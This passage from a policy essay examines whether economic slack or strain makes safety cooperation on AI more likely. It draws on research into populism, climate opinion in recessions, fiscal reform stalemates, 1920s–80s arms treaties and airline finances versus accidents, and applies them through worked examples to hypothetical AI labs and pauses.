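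Gan's race model makes the same distinction between a bigger prize and a general rise in income. The AI industry looks more like oil than farming, because its most valuable assets are models, chips and data centres that a few companies own and a government could seize or deny to a rival. A country could become much richer from AI and also have more reason to fear an attack.

### Fast growth that few people share

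In the European studies, recent changes in growth or employment matter more than differences in wealth between rich countries, which explain little. Wealth probably still affects how bad the consequences are, since post-war Europeans who lost their jobs mostly voted for new parties or protested rather than starting civil wars.

The evidence on distribution is thinner. Friedman says that growth must reach most of the population to do any good, but his historical cases are open to different readings and can't show this conclusively. In 2006 he warned that the median American income had fallen behind inflation for five years while GDP grew by 2.6% a year. Brueckner and Gruener found less support for extreme-right parties when workers received a larger share of national income, but the effect disappeared once they accounted for the parties' support in the previous period. They also found that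 growth did less to reduce extremism in more unequal countries. One would expect this if people there received less of the added income, although Brueckner and Gruener explain it differently.

AI could raise output while replacing many workers, a combination that these studies hardly cover. In past recessions, output fell and unemployment rose together, so researchers had little need to ask which of the two upset voters. If output and unemployment both rose, Brueckner and Gruener's figures would predict calmer politics, while Algan and colleagues' figures would predict a voter revolt. The second prediction seems more likely, because people notice losing a job but not a rise in GDP.

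Suppose a country has an income of 100. The richest tenth of the population gets 40 and everyone else gets 60. AI then raises the total by 10% in a year, and the richest tenth gets 9 of the extra 10. Most people are only 1.7% better off, and their share of income has fallen from 60% to about 55%. They are slightly better off than before but further behind the richest tenth, so growth would do little to soften the second of Friedman's comparisons, the one people make with others. If the richest tenth got 11, most people would be poorer even though the economy was growing faster than ever before.

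A government could change this by taxing the winners. EconPol's *Economic Causes for the Rise of Populist and Nationalist Movements* recommends welfare systems that protect people from economic crises, along with help for people and regions that feel left behind. In the example, moving 3 of the 9 from the richest tenth to the rest of the population would raise the rest's gain from 1.7% to 6.7% and still leave the richest tenth 15% better off. But people get used to higher incomes, so a single payment would probably win goodwill for only a few years. To keep most voters' support through a long transition, the government would have to keep raising their incomes.

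## Surveys of public support for costly protection in good and bad times

Rising incomes may keep voters tolerant without making them willing to pay for protection against a danger they have never seen. Climate policy is the best-measured case. Like limits on AI, it imposes costs on people now to avoid a shared harm later, and researchers have tracked public opinion on it through booms and recessions.

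### Belief in warming during the Great Recession

Americans became much less worried about the climate during the recession that began in late 2007. Belief in global warming fell from about 71% in 2008 to 57% in 2010, according to *Public opinion on climate change driven by political cues rather than economics*, a briefing from NCEL, a network of state legislators. In 2010, nearly half of Americans told the polling firm Gallup that people were exaggerating global warming, 15 points more than in 2007. Aton (2020), in *Skepticism soared during the last recession. Will it again?*, reports that the share did not fall back to its 2007 level until 2016.

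Kahn and Kotchen (2011) found in *Business cycle effects on concern about climate change* that when an American state's unemployment rate rose, its residents searched Google less often for "global warming" and more often for "unemployment". In national surveys, they also became less likely to think that warming was happening and less supportive of policies to limit it. The searches are useful evidence because no pollster prompted them, but people looking for work have less time to look up anything else, so fewer searches may not mean less concern.

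Scruggs and Benegal (2012) also thought economic insecurity was the most likely cause of the decline. Their paper, *Economic Conditions and Public Opinion on Climate Change*, reports that since the 1970s, concern about the environment has fallen in recessions and recovered afterwards. Scruggs and Benegal found that the business cycle mattered more than a country's wealth or a person's own income or job status, which is the opposite of what growth theory predicts.

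In *Do economic conditions affect climate change beliefs and support for climate action?*, Meyer (2022) estimated the size of the effect by following individual Americans after the recession. Each extra percentage point of local unemployment made people in the labour force three to five percentage points less likely to believe that climate change is real and requires action. Retired people and students barely reacted, according to *Do opinions regarding climate change adjust to economic conditions?* (2021), a press summary of Meyer's research.

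American unemployment rose by a little over three points between late 2008 and early 2010, and about two-thirds of adults were in the labour force. If Meyer's estimate applied nationally, the recession would account for about 7 to 11 points of the 14-point fall in belief, and another cause could explain the rest.

### Following the same people

Mildenberger and Leiserowitz (2017) found little sign that the recession was responsible. They surveyed the same 1,043 Americans in 2008 and 2011. According to Aton, people's climate attitudes did not weaken significantly when local unemployment rose, when house prices fell or when they said the recession had hurt them. Their attitudes did change with the environmental voting record of their representative in Congress.

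A survey that questions new people each time can easily make a difference between people look like a change in them. Suppose a 2010 poll finds that 50% of people whose income has fallen believe in global warming, compared with 60% of everyone else. Losing income appears to have lowered belief by ten percentage points. But a 2008 survey of the same people might have found 60% belief in the first group and 70% in the second. Belief would then have fallen by ten points in both groups, and losing income would have made no difference.

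Such a panel still couldn't show why both groups changed. Political leaders might have persuaded them, or news of the crash might have worried even people whose own finances were fine. In the second case, the recession would have reduced concern about climate change in both groups, so comparing people it hurt with people it didn't would show no difference. Scruggs and Benegal's claim that the business cycle matters more than personal circumstances is therefore compatible with most of what Mildenberger and Leiserowitz found.

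Meyer's result is harder to reconcile with the 2017 study's, because Meyer also followed individuals and found a strong effect of local unemployment. The 2017 study had a fairly small sample, with only 1,043 of the 2,164 people who completed the 2008 survey in its final data. But a rough calculation suggests that this should have been enough to detect an effect as large as Meyer's. If a fifth of them changed their answer and the rise in unemployment typically varied by two points from place to place, the margin of error would be about 1.4 points of belief per point of unemployment. Meyer's estimate, averaged over all adults, is about 2 to 3.3 points. The two studies used different questions and covered different years, which may explain some of the disagreement.

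Politics changed at the same time as the economy. In 2008, Republicans supported a presidential candidate, John McCain, who had his own climate policies. By the end of 2009, many of them were calling climate science a hoax. Someone who trusted Republican leaders could have become more sceptical even if they had lost no money in the recession.

It is hard to attribute all of the change in support to political cues, though, because representatives may change their votes after their constituents have already changed their minds. Politicians may also attack climate rules more often in a recession because voters are worried about jobs, in which case the cues are part of how the recession reduces support.

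### A bigger shock

The Covid-19 pandemic provided a test with a much sharper downturn. *COVID-19 led to a decline in climate and environmental concern* (Beiser-McGrath, 2022) used a large British panel that answered the same questions in November 2019 and June 2020. On a scale from 0 (full priority for economic growth) to 10 (full priority for the environment), the average answer moved 0.26 points towards growth. The share of people who named the climate or environment as the most important issue fell by 0.8 percentage points.

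The second result means little on its own, since a pandemic would push almost any other issue down the list. The first is more informative, but it is small. British output fell by about a fifth over the same period, but the government was paying most of furloughed workers' wages, so many households lost much less. Other events between the two surveys could also have affected the answers.

People who kept their jobs gave the environment lower priority than before, while people who remained unemployed gave it higher priority. People who had felt able to pay their bills before the pandemic and then began to worry about them also shifted substantially towards favouring growth. Beiser-McGrath compares this to loss aversion, the tendency to care more about losing something than about gaining it. If that is right, fear of losing slack threatens public support more than having no slack does.

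### Money and existing values

Extra income may simply let people act on the values they already hold. Böhmelt and Zhang (2023), in *Supporting environmental protection in good and bad economic circumstances*, used a German panel that ran from 2013 to 2018. People placed themselves on a seven-point scale between putting growth first and putting the fight against climate change first. When the same person's income changed by one step on a 13-step scale, their support for climate action changed by about

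−0.063 + 0.009 × L,

where L is how left-wing they were, from 1 to 11. For the most left-wing people, a one-step rise in income added about 0.04 points. For the most right-wing, it subtracted about 0.05. For the average German, who scored about 6.5, it made almost no difference.

Böhmelt and Zhang found a similar pattern in American surveys. Each step to the political left was associated with 0.36 points more support for climate action, on a five-point scale, among people with the lowest incomes and 0.64 points more among those with the highest. Each American survey had different respondents, so the difference between income groups may be partly because richer people follow politics more closely and hold views closer to their party's.

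This evidence only modestly supports the idea that economic slack makes people careful. A rise in everyone's income might make cautious voters more willing to pay for AI safety while making voters who want faster growth more impatient for that growth.

Costs that people notice seem to matter more. *Economic insecurity, greenlash and the demand for climate policies in Europe* (2026) links feelings of economic insecurity to lower support for pollution taxes across 17 countries. *How resilient is public support for carbon pricing?*, by Sommer and Konc, found that support for carbon prices in Germany was very stable between 2019 and 2022 but fell among people with high energy costs. *Energy cost concerns as driver of carbon pricing opposition* reports less support among Germans who suffered hardship when heating became more expensive after Russia invaded Ukraine.

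Clean Energy Wire's *Fewer people in Germany ready to accept economic losses to save climate* reports that the share of Germans prepared to accept lower growth to protect the climate fell from nearly 65% in a 2022 survey to about 52% in late 2025. Over the same period, the economy replaced the climate as Germans' biggest worry.

### American opinion on the speed of AI

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast. In February 2026, 63% said so in Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), while 19% thought the speed was about right and 2% thought it too slow. In a YouGov (2026) poll in early May, 71% said AI was moving too fast. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (AP-NORC, 2026), published in October, reported 64%, with 27% saying "about right" and 8% "too slow".

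These figures don't show a trend, because the pollsters asked different questions. In February, for example, 16% said they weren't sure, while the three answers in October add up to 99%. Pew Research Center (2026) allows a better comparison because it repeated a question. It found that 50% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI in June 2025 and 52% were a year later, a change that could be due to chance.

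Unlike climate change, AI does not yet divide Americans much by party. In another YouGov poll, ending on 1 June, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly. President Trump opposes slowing AI down because he fears China would gain an advantage, so many Republicans currently disagree with their party's leader. But Republican leaders took only about a year to turn against climate policy, and the same could happen with AI. A recession would give politicians of either party a reason to blame AI companies or AI rules for lost jobs.

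Fear for jobs is about as common as concern over speed. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a poll published in March, seven in ten Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. CBS News (2026) found in May that a majority expected AI to take jobs away.

The evidence on age is mixed. In the Quinnipiac poll, the youngest adults were the most pessimistic about jobs, but CBS found that younger people were somewhat less likely than older people to expect losses. YouGov found that 28% of adults under 45 were comfortable with the pace of AI, compared with 18% of older adults. If Quinnipiac is right about the young, their greater comfort with that pace is a small sign that fear for jobs isn't the only reason people want AI to slow down.

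### When hardship strengthens support for limits

In the climate studies, people had reason to think that protection would eliminate jobs or raise their bills, but many people may expect limits on AI to save jobs. A recession could therefore weaken support for climate rules, while job losses caused by AI could strengthen support for limiting AI.

Suppose a government is considering a one-year pause on releasing more capable AI systems. The pause would cost every household $500 in higher prices and delayed benefits. Anyone out of work for the year loses $20,000. The table shows what four workers could expect to gain or lose.

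| Worker | Effect of the pause on their job | Expected gain or loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse in a secure job | None | −$500 |
| Carmaker's employee, laid off in an ordinary recession | None | −$500 |
| Translator with a 10% chance of being replaced by AI | Removes the 10% risk | +$1,500 |
| Electrician, laid off when data-centre building slowed | Cuts the chance of new work by 10 points | −$2,500 |

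The nurse and the carmaker's employee face the same $500 cost, but it hurts far more without a wage. This is how a recession usually reduces support for protection. The translator would gain from the pause, and would want it more as AI improved. The electrician might blame the AI industry for the layoff and still oppose limits that would delay the next building project. So for hardship to increase support for limits, voters must connect it with AI and also think that limits would help.

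Voters consider more than their own gains and losses. Someone who has already lost a job to AI might support a pause out of anger or to protect their children's prospects, even if it came too late to save their own job.

### Protecting jobs or preventing catastrophe

Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that about eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many wanted the government to protect workers. If both figures are 80%, at least 60% of adults wanted both, so the totals cannot show which concern makes people want AI to slow down.

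"Human control" can also mean different things. A safety researcher may mean that people can shut down a powerful system even if it resists, while a truck driver may mean that a person should be at the wheel. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that his main concern about AI was job losses, including his own. A law requiring human drivers would protect his job but would not stop a company from training a dangerous model. If existing systems can already drive trucks, a limit on training new models might reduce the danger and still leave him unemployed.

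The AP-NORC respondents could also call every goal important without giving anything up. Most rated economic growth highly too, as did about half for promoting innovation and slightly fewer for competing with China. This suggests that the public cares less than the president does about staying ahead, but it doesn't show how much growth people would sacrifice for safety. The German question about accepting lower growth for the climate comes closer to testing that, and support for accepting it fell by 13 points in about three years.

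Compensation could show whether people want limits on AI more because they fear for their jobs or because they fear a catastrophe. If a government replaced the wages of everyone who lost work to AI, people who mainly feared for their jobs would have less reason to want limits, but the fear of catastrophe would be unaffected. Widely shared prosperity could then reduce public support for slowing AI, even though more people could afford the cost.

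Researchers could separate the motives more directly with a survey experiment. They could randomly assign people to read about layoffs caused by AI or equally large layoffs caused by an oil shock, and record how financially secure each person was. They would then ask everyone about two policies: banning the replacement of workers with AI, and requiring safety tests for new models even though the requirement would eliminate some jobs. If reading about AI layoffs raised support only for the ban, a real wave of such layoffs would probably do little to help prevent catastrophes, even if limits on AI became very popular.

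## Reforms and arms treaties made under economic strain

Governments often make painful decisions in bad economic times, when voters are least willing to accept them. Countries have raised taxes in the middle of a currency crisis, and rival navies have scrapped new battleships during a slump. These cases are the best evidence against the idea that slack makes safety cooperation more likely. Rivals may put off an agreement for as long as they can afford to keep competing.

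### Waiting for the other side to give in

In *Why Are Stabilizations Delayed?*, Alesina and Drazen (1991) ask why governments let large deficits and high inflation continue for years after everyone agrees that they must end. They attribute the delay to disagreement over who will pay. Each group holds out, hoping that another will give in first and accept most of the tax increase. Economists call this a war of attrition.

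A group should hold out for another month if the expected gain is larger than the cost. The expected gain is the chance that the other side gives in that month, multiplied by what the group would then save. Suppose that business and labour must pay 100 between them to close a deficit. Whichever gives in first pays 70 and the other pays 30, so winning saves 40. Each month of delay also costs both groups something through inflation, and neither knows the other's cost. If each thinks the other's monthly cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10, a group whose own cost is c should hold out for

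40 × (1/c − 1/10) months.

| Group's monthly cost of delay | Months it holds out | If higher inflation doubles everyone's costs | If the loser must pay 80 instead of 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 2 | 16 | 8 | 24 |
| 1 | 36 | 18 | 54 |

If delay costs business 2 a month and labour 5, labour gives in after four months. It has lost 20 by then and still has to pay the 70. The two sides would settle at once if they had to split the bill equally, because neither would gain by waiting. They would also settle at once if each knew the other's costs, because the side with more to lose would see that it could not win.

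In this model, slack prolongs the stalemate. Alesina and Drazen expect countries to delay reform longer if they can soften the harm from inflation, for example with wages that rise automatically with prices, and to end the delay sooner if the crisis is deeper.

France in the 1920s fits the model well. In the autumn of 1922 the finance minister proposed raising income tax by 20% for everyone. Conservatives wanted higher taxes on goods, Socialists wanted a tax on capital, and parliament did nothing for 18 months while inflation rose and money left the country. Prime Minister Raymond Poincaré stabilised the budget in 1926 with a plan much like the one he had put forward in 1924. The 1926 plan cut tax rates for the richest and raised taxes on people of moderate means.

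France had another stalemate over its deficits in the 1930s, when prices were falling, and the problem was still unsolved when war broke out. Alesina and Drazen suggest that the parties may not have found the fiscal crisis painful enough to give in. Hardship therefore encourages agreement only if delay hurts the people who can block it.

AI companies could get stuck in the same way if they all wanted to slow down but disagreed about who should give up the most. Spare cash would let them argue for longer. But the main harm from delaying an agreement is a growing risk of disaster, which nobody feels from month to month, and racing may be profitable in the meantime. A company would feel pressure to settle if the race were losing it money.

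### Which crises lead to reform

Easterly and Drazen (2001), in *Do Crises Induce Reform?*, found that the type of crisis matters. Countries that had suffered extreme inflation later performed better than those where inflation had been only moderately high. The same was true of countries where foreign currency had cost far more on the black market than at the official rate. There was no similar pattern after large budget deficits, large current account deficits or falling output. This fits the war of attrition, since extreme inflation hurts almost everyone every day, while a government can often cover a deficit by borrowing. But the evidence is indirect, because later performance can improve for reasons other than reform, and Easterly and Drazen say foreign aid may help explain their results.

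*The Needle in the Haystack* (Duval, Furceri and Miethe, 2018) records when 26 advanced economies opened industries such as electricity to competition, made it easier to dismiss permanent or temporary workers, or cut unemployment benefits. It then tests many combinations of about two dozen possible causes to see which ones consistently mattered for these reforms.

On average, a country had about a 2.5% chance each year of making a major reform of permanent workers' job protection. A rise of ten percentage points in unemployment was associated with a rise of about five points in that chance. An annual chance of 2.5% gives a country a 22% chance of making such a reform within ten years, while an annual chance of 7.5% gives it a 54% chance.

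Duval and colleagues conclude that crises induce reform, but their detailed results are mixed. Their separate measure of an open economic crisis was a weak predictor of reform in any of the four areas. When they compared each country with its own average, unemployment became a much weaker predictor of job-protection reforms. Much of its effect seems to come from countries with chronically high unemployment, a condition that sudden economic strain would not reproduce. Reforms of product markets and temporary contracts were more likely when other countries were making them too.

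The reforms in this study removed protections or cut benefits, whereas an AI safety law would usually add rules. A government that loosens employment law in a recession to create jobs might loosen AI rules for the same reason.

*The Political Costs of Reforms* (Ciminelli, Furceri and colleagues, 2019), an International Monetary Fund (IMF) study of 90 countries, found that crises did not encourage liberalising reforms on average. Recessions tended to lead to looser rules on trade, employment and domestic finance, while banking crises led to tighter rules on finance. One explanation is that governments act against whatever they think caused the trouble. If so, an ordinary recession might weaken AI rules, while a crash that people blamed on AI companies could strengthen them.

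### Keeping a reform after passing it

A crisis can help a reform pass, but it does not ensure that the reform lasts. Ciminelli and colleagues studied elections in 66 democracies between 1973 and 2014. A major reform in the year before an election lowered the governing coalition's vote share by about three percentage points and its leader's chance of re-election by about 17 points. Reforms made earlier in the term had no clear effect on the vote.

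Governments lost votes mainly when they made reforms in a weak economy. In good times, reforms of trade, employment and product markets won votes. *Navigating the Treacherous Political Economy of Structural Reform* (Furceri, Ostry and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the loss for reforms in recessionary election years was almost twice the average. The true penalty could be larger, because governments tend to attempt unpopular reforms when they have enough support to survive them.

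Voters may blame a reform passed during a recession for the recession itself, and workers who lose their jobs because of the reform find it harder to get new ones. The benefits also arrive slowly. Furceri and colleagues estimate that a major reform raises output by very little at first and by about 1% after five years. An AI safety law would be even harder to defend by its benefits, since the main one would be preventing a disaster. Ciminelli and colleagues found that tightening rules had little effect on votes overall but did lose votes when the economy was weak.

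Voters have rewarded some governments that reformed in hard times. Spain's governing party increased its share of the vote in 1979 after introducing economic reforms and a democratic constitution during a slowdown. Peru's president, Alberto Fujimori, raised the prices of some basic goods by up to 3,000% in 1990, during a deep recession. He won re-election in 1995 with 64% of the vote, but by then the economy was growing by 7% a year. He had also dissolved parliament in 1992 when it delayed his laws, so Peru is a poor model for democratic reform.

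Recovery brings a different danger, because people may forget why they accepted the rules. Duval and colleagues cite research by Campos and Horvath that found good economic conditions make reforms easier to reverse. Governments have also often weakened financial rules in good times.

Hard times could still lead to more reforms that last. If high unemployment triples the chance that a reform starts, as the estimate for permanent workers suggests, fewer reforms would last only if it also cut their chance of surviving by more than two-thirds. The election studies can't settle this because they measure votes, not how long reforms last. They do suggest that a government that passes an AI law in a crisis should delay the most expensive requirements until the economy recovers, if it can safely wait.

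### Battleships in 1922

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were planning or building expensive new battleships. Britain had large war debts and about two million unemployed in 1921, and its government had appointed a committee under Sir Eric Geddes to cut public spending. Japan's navy took nearly a third of its government's budget. The United States was much richer, but it was in a sharp recession, and many members of Congress didn't want to pay for the ships.

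In November 1921 the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by offering to scrap 30 American capital ships, the largest warships, if Britain and Japan made similar cuts. Under the treaty that followed in February 1922, the United States and Britain could each keep 525,000 tons of capital ships, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. All five agreed to build no new capital ships for ten years, with a few exceptions.

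Economic strain helped because the treaty saved money. Governments could stop paying for half-built ships almost immediately, and because of the agreed ratios, none fell further behind by stopping. The hypothetical Lab B would gain from an agreement in the same way.

The bargaining also resembled a war of attrition in which one side knew how far the other would go. Japan's navy wanted a fleet 70% as large as the American one. American codebreakers learned from Japanese telegrams that Tokyo would accept 60% if it had to, so Hughes could hold out until Tokyo accepted that figure.

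The treaty depended on American slack as well as on British and Japanese strain. The United States could have outbuilt both rivals if Congress had been willing to pay, which gave Hughes something valuable to offer and made the alternative to a treaty frightening to Japan.

### Why the treaty stopped at ships

The same governments discussed limits on armies and aircraft, which would also have saved money, but agreed on none. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) explains the difference by how easily each side could check on the others. A battleship takes years to build and is hard to hide, so spies and newspapers could detect serious cheating. But a factory could switch from airliners to bombers, and a country with conscription could expand its army quickly. Reliable checks on armies and aircraft would have required inspectors, who might have seen other things that governments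 wanted to hide.

Britain's shortage of money made it harder for the country to accept inspection. The Admiralty warned in 1932 that some stocks of war material had fallen to a "dangerously low level", which was tolerable only as long as other countries didn't know. Britain had promised to help defend France against Germany, and inspectors might have shown the French that the promise was worth little. An AI company in financial trouble could have the same reason to keep auditors out, because signs of weakness might frighten its investors or encourage a rival to speed up.

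Coe and Vaynman describe the temptation to cheat with a formula. Suppose that a country working in secret has a 10% chance each month of completing a weapon that would leave it 100 better off than being caught. The work costs 4 a month, so cheating has an expected value of 6. The country loses up to 20 in benefits from the agreement if its rival detects the work or if the weapon is completed. Ignoring the small effect of discounting, the agreement can hold if

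20 × (0.1 + 0.9 × d) ≥ 6,

where d is the monthly chance of detecting unfinished work. The rival therefore needs at least a 22% chance of detecting it. If a squeeze makes the country feel the cost of the work as 7 instead of 4, a 6% chance is enough. But if the weapon is worth 250 instead of 100, the rival needs an 89% chance even during the squeeze. Strain can make up for somewhat weaker monitoring, but a large enough prize swamps the effect.

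Iraq shows that even severe hardship may not produce an agreement that both sides can verify. It was under sanctions after the 1991 Gulf War and had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996. Saddam Hussein still obstructed inspections, because the United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him and inspectors would have seen how his guards protected him. The United States took this as a sign that he was hiding weapons, and invaded in 2003. Iraq planned to restart the programmes once sanctions ended, so the hardship had not changed what Saddam wanted.

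Training a large AI model takes a lot of electricity and specialised chips, so, like building a battleship, it is easier to detect than drafting soldiers. Checking what the chips are doing is harder and could expose a company's trade secrets or a government's military plans, and a recession would not change that.

### Rearmament in the Depression

Economic strain did not reliably lead to arms control in the 1930s, though the decade began with an agreement. In April 1930, a few months into the Great Depression, the United States, Britain and Japan agreed in London to extend their naval limits to smaller warships and prolong the break in battleship building until 1936.

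The Depression then helped bring to power people who didn't want arms limits. The Nazis, whose vote had surged during the slump, took office in January 1933 and withdrew Germany from the world disarmament conference that October. Japan's army seized Manchuria in 1931 and gained influence over the government in Tokyo. In December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the Washington treaty, and the treaty's limits expired two years later.

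Arming also no longer took much away from other production, because so many workers and factories were idle. For the United States and Germany, military spending was partly a way to relieve hardship. In 1933 the United States assigned $238 million of public works money to building warships, within the treaty limits. Germany rearmed while unemployment fell from about six million to under one million in 1937.

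Poverty alone does not explain Japan's rearmament, because the economy was already growing when Japan gave notice to end the treaty. Finance minister Takahashi Korekiyo had borrowed heavily to revive the economy, partly through military spending, and Japan had recovered earlier than most countries. When Takahashi later tried to restrain military spending, rebel army officers murdered him in February 1936. The Depression seems to have damaged arms control mainly through politics, and that damage continued after the economy improved.

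### The Soviet Union in the 1980s

The end of the Cold War is the most famous case of economic decline leading to restraint. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *American Grand Strategy* (2015) gives a common account, in which the West's stronger economies let it sustain a competition that eventually bankrupted Moscow. Brooks and Wohlforth, in *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War*, argue that changes in how the world organised production put more pressure on Soviet foreign policy than earlier scholars had recognised. Western companies were spreading their production across many countries, and the Soviet Union was largely shut out of these networks.

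English (2002), in *Power, Ideas, and New Evidence on the Cold War's End*, replied that economic explanations leave out the "new thinkers" around Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in 1985. Hardly anyone doubts that Soviet political leaders wanted a smaller and cheaper military by the late 1980s. It is less clear whether other leaders would have responded to the same problems by making agreements rather than cutting living standards.

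The INF Treaty on intermediate-range missiles, between the United States and the Soviet Union, gives some evidence on whether economic strain makes arms treaties more likely. The first negotiations, from 1980 to 1983, failed even though the Soviet economy was already struggling. By the time the two countries signed the treaty in December 1987, the price of oil, a major Soviet export, had roughly halved, and Gorbachev had replaced older and more cautious leaders. Both changes came between the failure and the success, so we can't tell from the timing which mattered more.

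The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty was not an obvious way for the Soviet Union to save money. The Soviet Union had to destroy 1,846 missiles, most of which it had already paid for, while the United States destroyed 846. A government that mainly wanted to cut its budget had more to gain from reducing its army. Gorbachev announced such a reduction a year later, promising to cut 500,000 troops without waiting for the West to do the same.

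Inspection was again a major obstacle. Satellites could miss the missiles' mobile launchers, so the United States first proposed inspections anywhere and at any time. The Soviet Union feared that inspectors would learn about its other weapons, and American officials eventually realised that they couldn't accept Soviet inspectors at their own most sensitive sites either. According to Coe and Vaynman, the two sides succeeded by agreeing on narrower inspections, including the use of a sensor that could identify banned missiles leaving a factory without revealing the design of other missiles. Soviet leaders had also decided that their generals were resisting inspection partly to hide waste and incompetence. That decision reflected a change of judgement rather than a lack of money, though economic trouble may have made the leaders less patient with the generals.

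Political upheaval could also explain why crises sometimes lead to treaties. Vaynman, in *Enemies in Agreement*, counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713 and argues that they become more likely when domestic politics makes a rival harder to predict. If a government is 90% sure that its enemy will cheat, it won't negotiate. If a change of leadership lowers that to 50%, an agreement with strict monitoring may be worth trying. In 1986 Gorbachev's advisers were studying Ronald Reagan's falling popularity while American officials were trying to judge whether the new Soviet leaders were sincere. A recession could create this opportunity by bringing down a government, but an election during a boom could also create it.

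Fear can also lead governments to cooperate. According to *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control Negotiations*, a history published by the American Foreign Service Association, the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 first pushed American and Soviet leaders towards serious nuclear arms control. Neither country was short of money in the way Britain had been in 1921. A frightening AI accident might therefore do more for cooperation than a recession, with less risk of bringing extremists to power.

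### Two kinds of strain

In 1921, the naval powers were short of money because of the arms race, or at least could save a lot by ending it. In the 1930s, Germany and Japan treated rearmament as part of their economic recovery, so limiting arms seemed to threaten that recovery. Economic strain therefore makes cooperation more likely when countries can't afford to keep racing, but less likely when they expect restraint to hurt their economies.

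Two more imaginary AI companies show how the same shortage of cash can lead in opposite directions.

| | Lab C | Lab D |
|---|---|---|
| Cash | 25 | 5 |
| Bills due this year | 20 | 20 |
| Cost of training a new model | 60 | 60 |
| Money the new model would bring in this year | 30 | 80 |
| Left over if it trains the model | −25 | 5 |
| Left over if it pauses | 5 | −15 |

Neither lab has much slack. Lab C's investors and customers have become wary, so it would go broke if it raced and would welcome an agreement to pause. Lab D can pay its bills only by producing a new model that attracts more money. It might not survive a pause, even if it believed one was right. A joint pause could persuade some of its investors to wait, since no rival would be pulling ahead, but it would still have to pay its suppliers.

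Economic strain is therefore most likely to help agreements that reduce spending, such as a limit on the size of training runs, and it helps less with measures that add costs. The naval treaties had the advantage that scrapping a ship was cheaper than finishing it, and most governments could check the result without paying for inspectors.

A company can also experience the two kinds of strain in turn. During an investment boom, a company that has borrowed against future growth may resemble Lab D. If the boom ends and investors stop paying for new models, it may come to resemble Lab C. The best time to propose a pause could be soon after that, before companies have cut their safety teams or governments have stepped in to keep the race going. But a government that feared losing to a foreign rival might replace the lost funding, and Lab C would no longer need an agreement.

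The same test applies to countries. The United States and China, which are now discussing AI safeguards, would both have a budgetary reason to agree on limits if AI spending were taking money from things their leaders valued more. If data centres and chip factories were instead supporting jobs, a recession would make limits harder to accept.

Even a race that loses money may be worth continuing if the prize is large enough. Suppose Lab C thinks the new model would give it a 5% chance of a permanent lead worth 1,000. That chance is worth 50, so borrowing the missing 25 looks sensible. A battleship race offered no such prize, because a rival could always build more ships later. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* notes that some nuclear agreements rested partly on each side accepting parity and its own vulnerability, and that an AI race for a lasting monopoly may offer no similar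 basis for restraint. If investors and governments believe such a lead is possible, a shortage of cash will do little to stop the race, because somebody will be willing to lend.

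## Company finances and safety records

Airlines, factories and hospitals record accidents every year, so researchers can use thousands of cases to test whether companies become safer when they have more money. Arms treaties between rival governments are rare and provide far fewer cases. Most studies of this question measured companies' profits, debts or cash flow, none of which is quite the same as slack.

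### Airline profits and accidents

The best-known study, *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990), covers 35 large American passenger airlines between 1957 and 1986. It compares each airline's accident rate with its operating margin in the previous year, which is the share of revenue left after running costs but before interest and tax. It uses the previous year's margin because an accident can itself reduce profits. It also controls for flight length, experience, foreign and Alaskan flying, and anything that affected every airline in the same year.

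An airline with a margin 7.6 percentage points higher had about 7.4% fewer accidents, equivalent to a fall from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million departures at the rates of the early 1980s. This estimate narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance. But when Rose compared each airline with its own long-run average, the effect was larger and more precisely estimated. It is therefore hard to attribute the link simply to some airlines having better managers, who both make more money and avoid accidents.

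Smaller airlines account for most of the effect. The next table compares each airline with its own average. "Incidents" are hazards that did not lead to serious injury or damage, and Rose had figures for them only from 1981 to 1986.

| Average departures a year | Change in accidents for each extra point of margin | Change in reported incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Under 75,000 | −2.8% | −4.2% |
| 75,000 to 225,000 | −1.8% | −2.7% |
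| Over 225,000 | −0.7% | +0.7% |

For the largest airlines, such as American, Delta and United, the true effect on accidents could easily be zero. Rose suggests that these airlines may find it easier to borrow, or that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) may watch them more closely. The incident figures rule out an equal effect at airlines of every size, though the accident figures alone do not. The largest airlines show a small rise in reported incidents, possibly because careful airlines report more of their incidents.

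A high margin does not guarantee slack, because an airline may owe most of its profit to lenders. Rose also measured how easily profits covered interest payments and how far short-term assets exceeded short-term debts, which both come closer to slack. Medium-sized airlines that scored higher on either measure had fewer incidents, but small airlines that scored higher had more, a result Rose found difficult to interpret. The study therefore supports a link between profits and safety better than one between slack and safety.

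Debt seems to affect safety most at airlines that are already in financial trouble. Dionne, Gagné and colleagues (1997), in *Debt, moral hazard and airline safety*, argue that borrowing could in theory help safety by making investment more efficient, or harm it through moral hazard, in which managers take more risks because somebody else bears part of the loss. They found that the benefit was larger at financially healthy airlines and the moral hazard larger at struggling ones. According to Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, the evidence that debt affected accidents came only from airlines that owed more than their assets were worth.

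In a study of 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007, Madsen (2013) found instead that accidents were most likely when an airline was close to its profit target. According to Brigham Young University, which publicised the research, the likelihood of an accident fell by 7% for every 10% that profits differed from the target. An airline 30% below its target would then be about a fifth less likely to have an accident than one that just met it. Madsen argues that managers who can almost reach a target are tempted to close the gap by spending less on safety. If AI companies behave the same way, they could be more dangerous in the weeks before a funding round than during a year when they are clearly failing.

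*Flying safe* (Khadivar, Fardnia and Walker, 2025) describes the research on airline profits and safety as mixed, although several later studies agree with Rose. The results may be mixed because an airline can raise its profits for a while by neglecting safety.

### Three changes in cash flow

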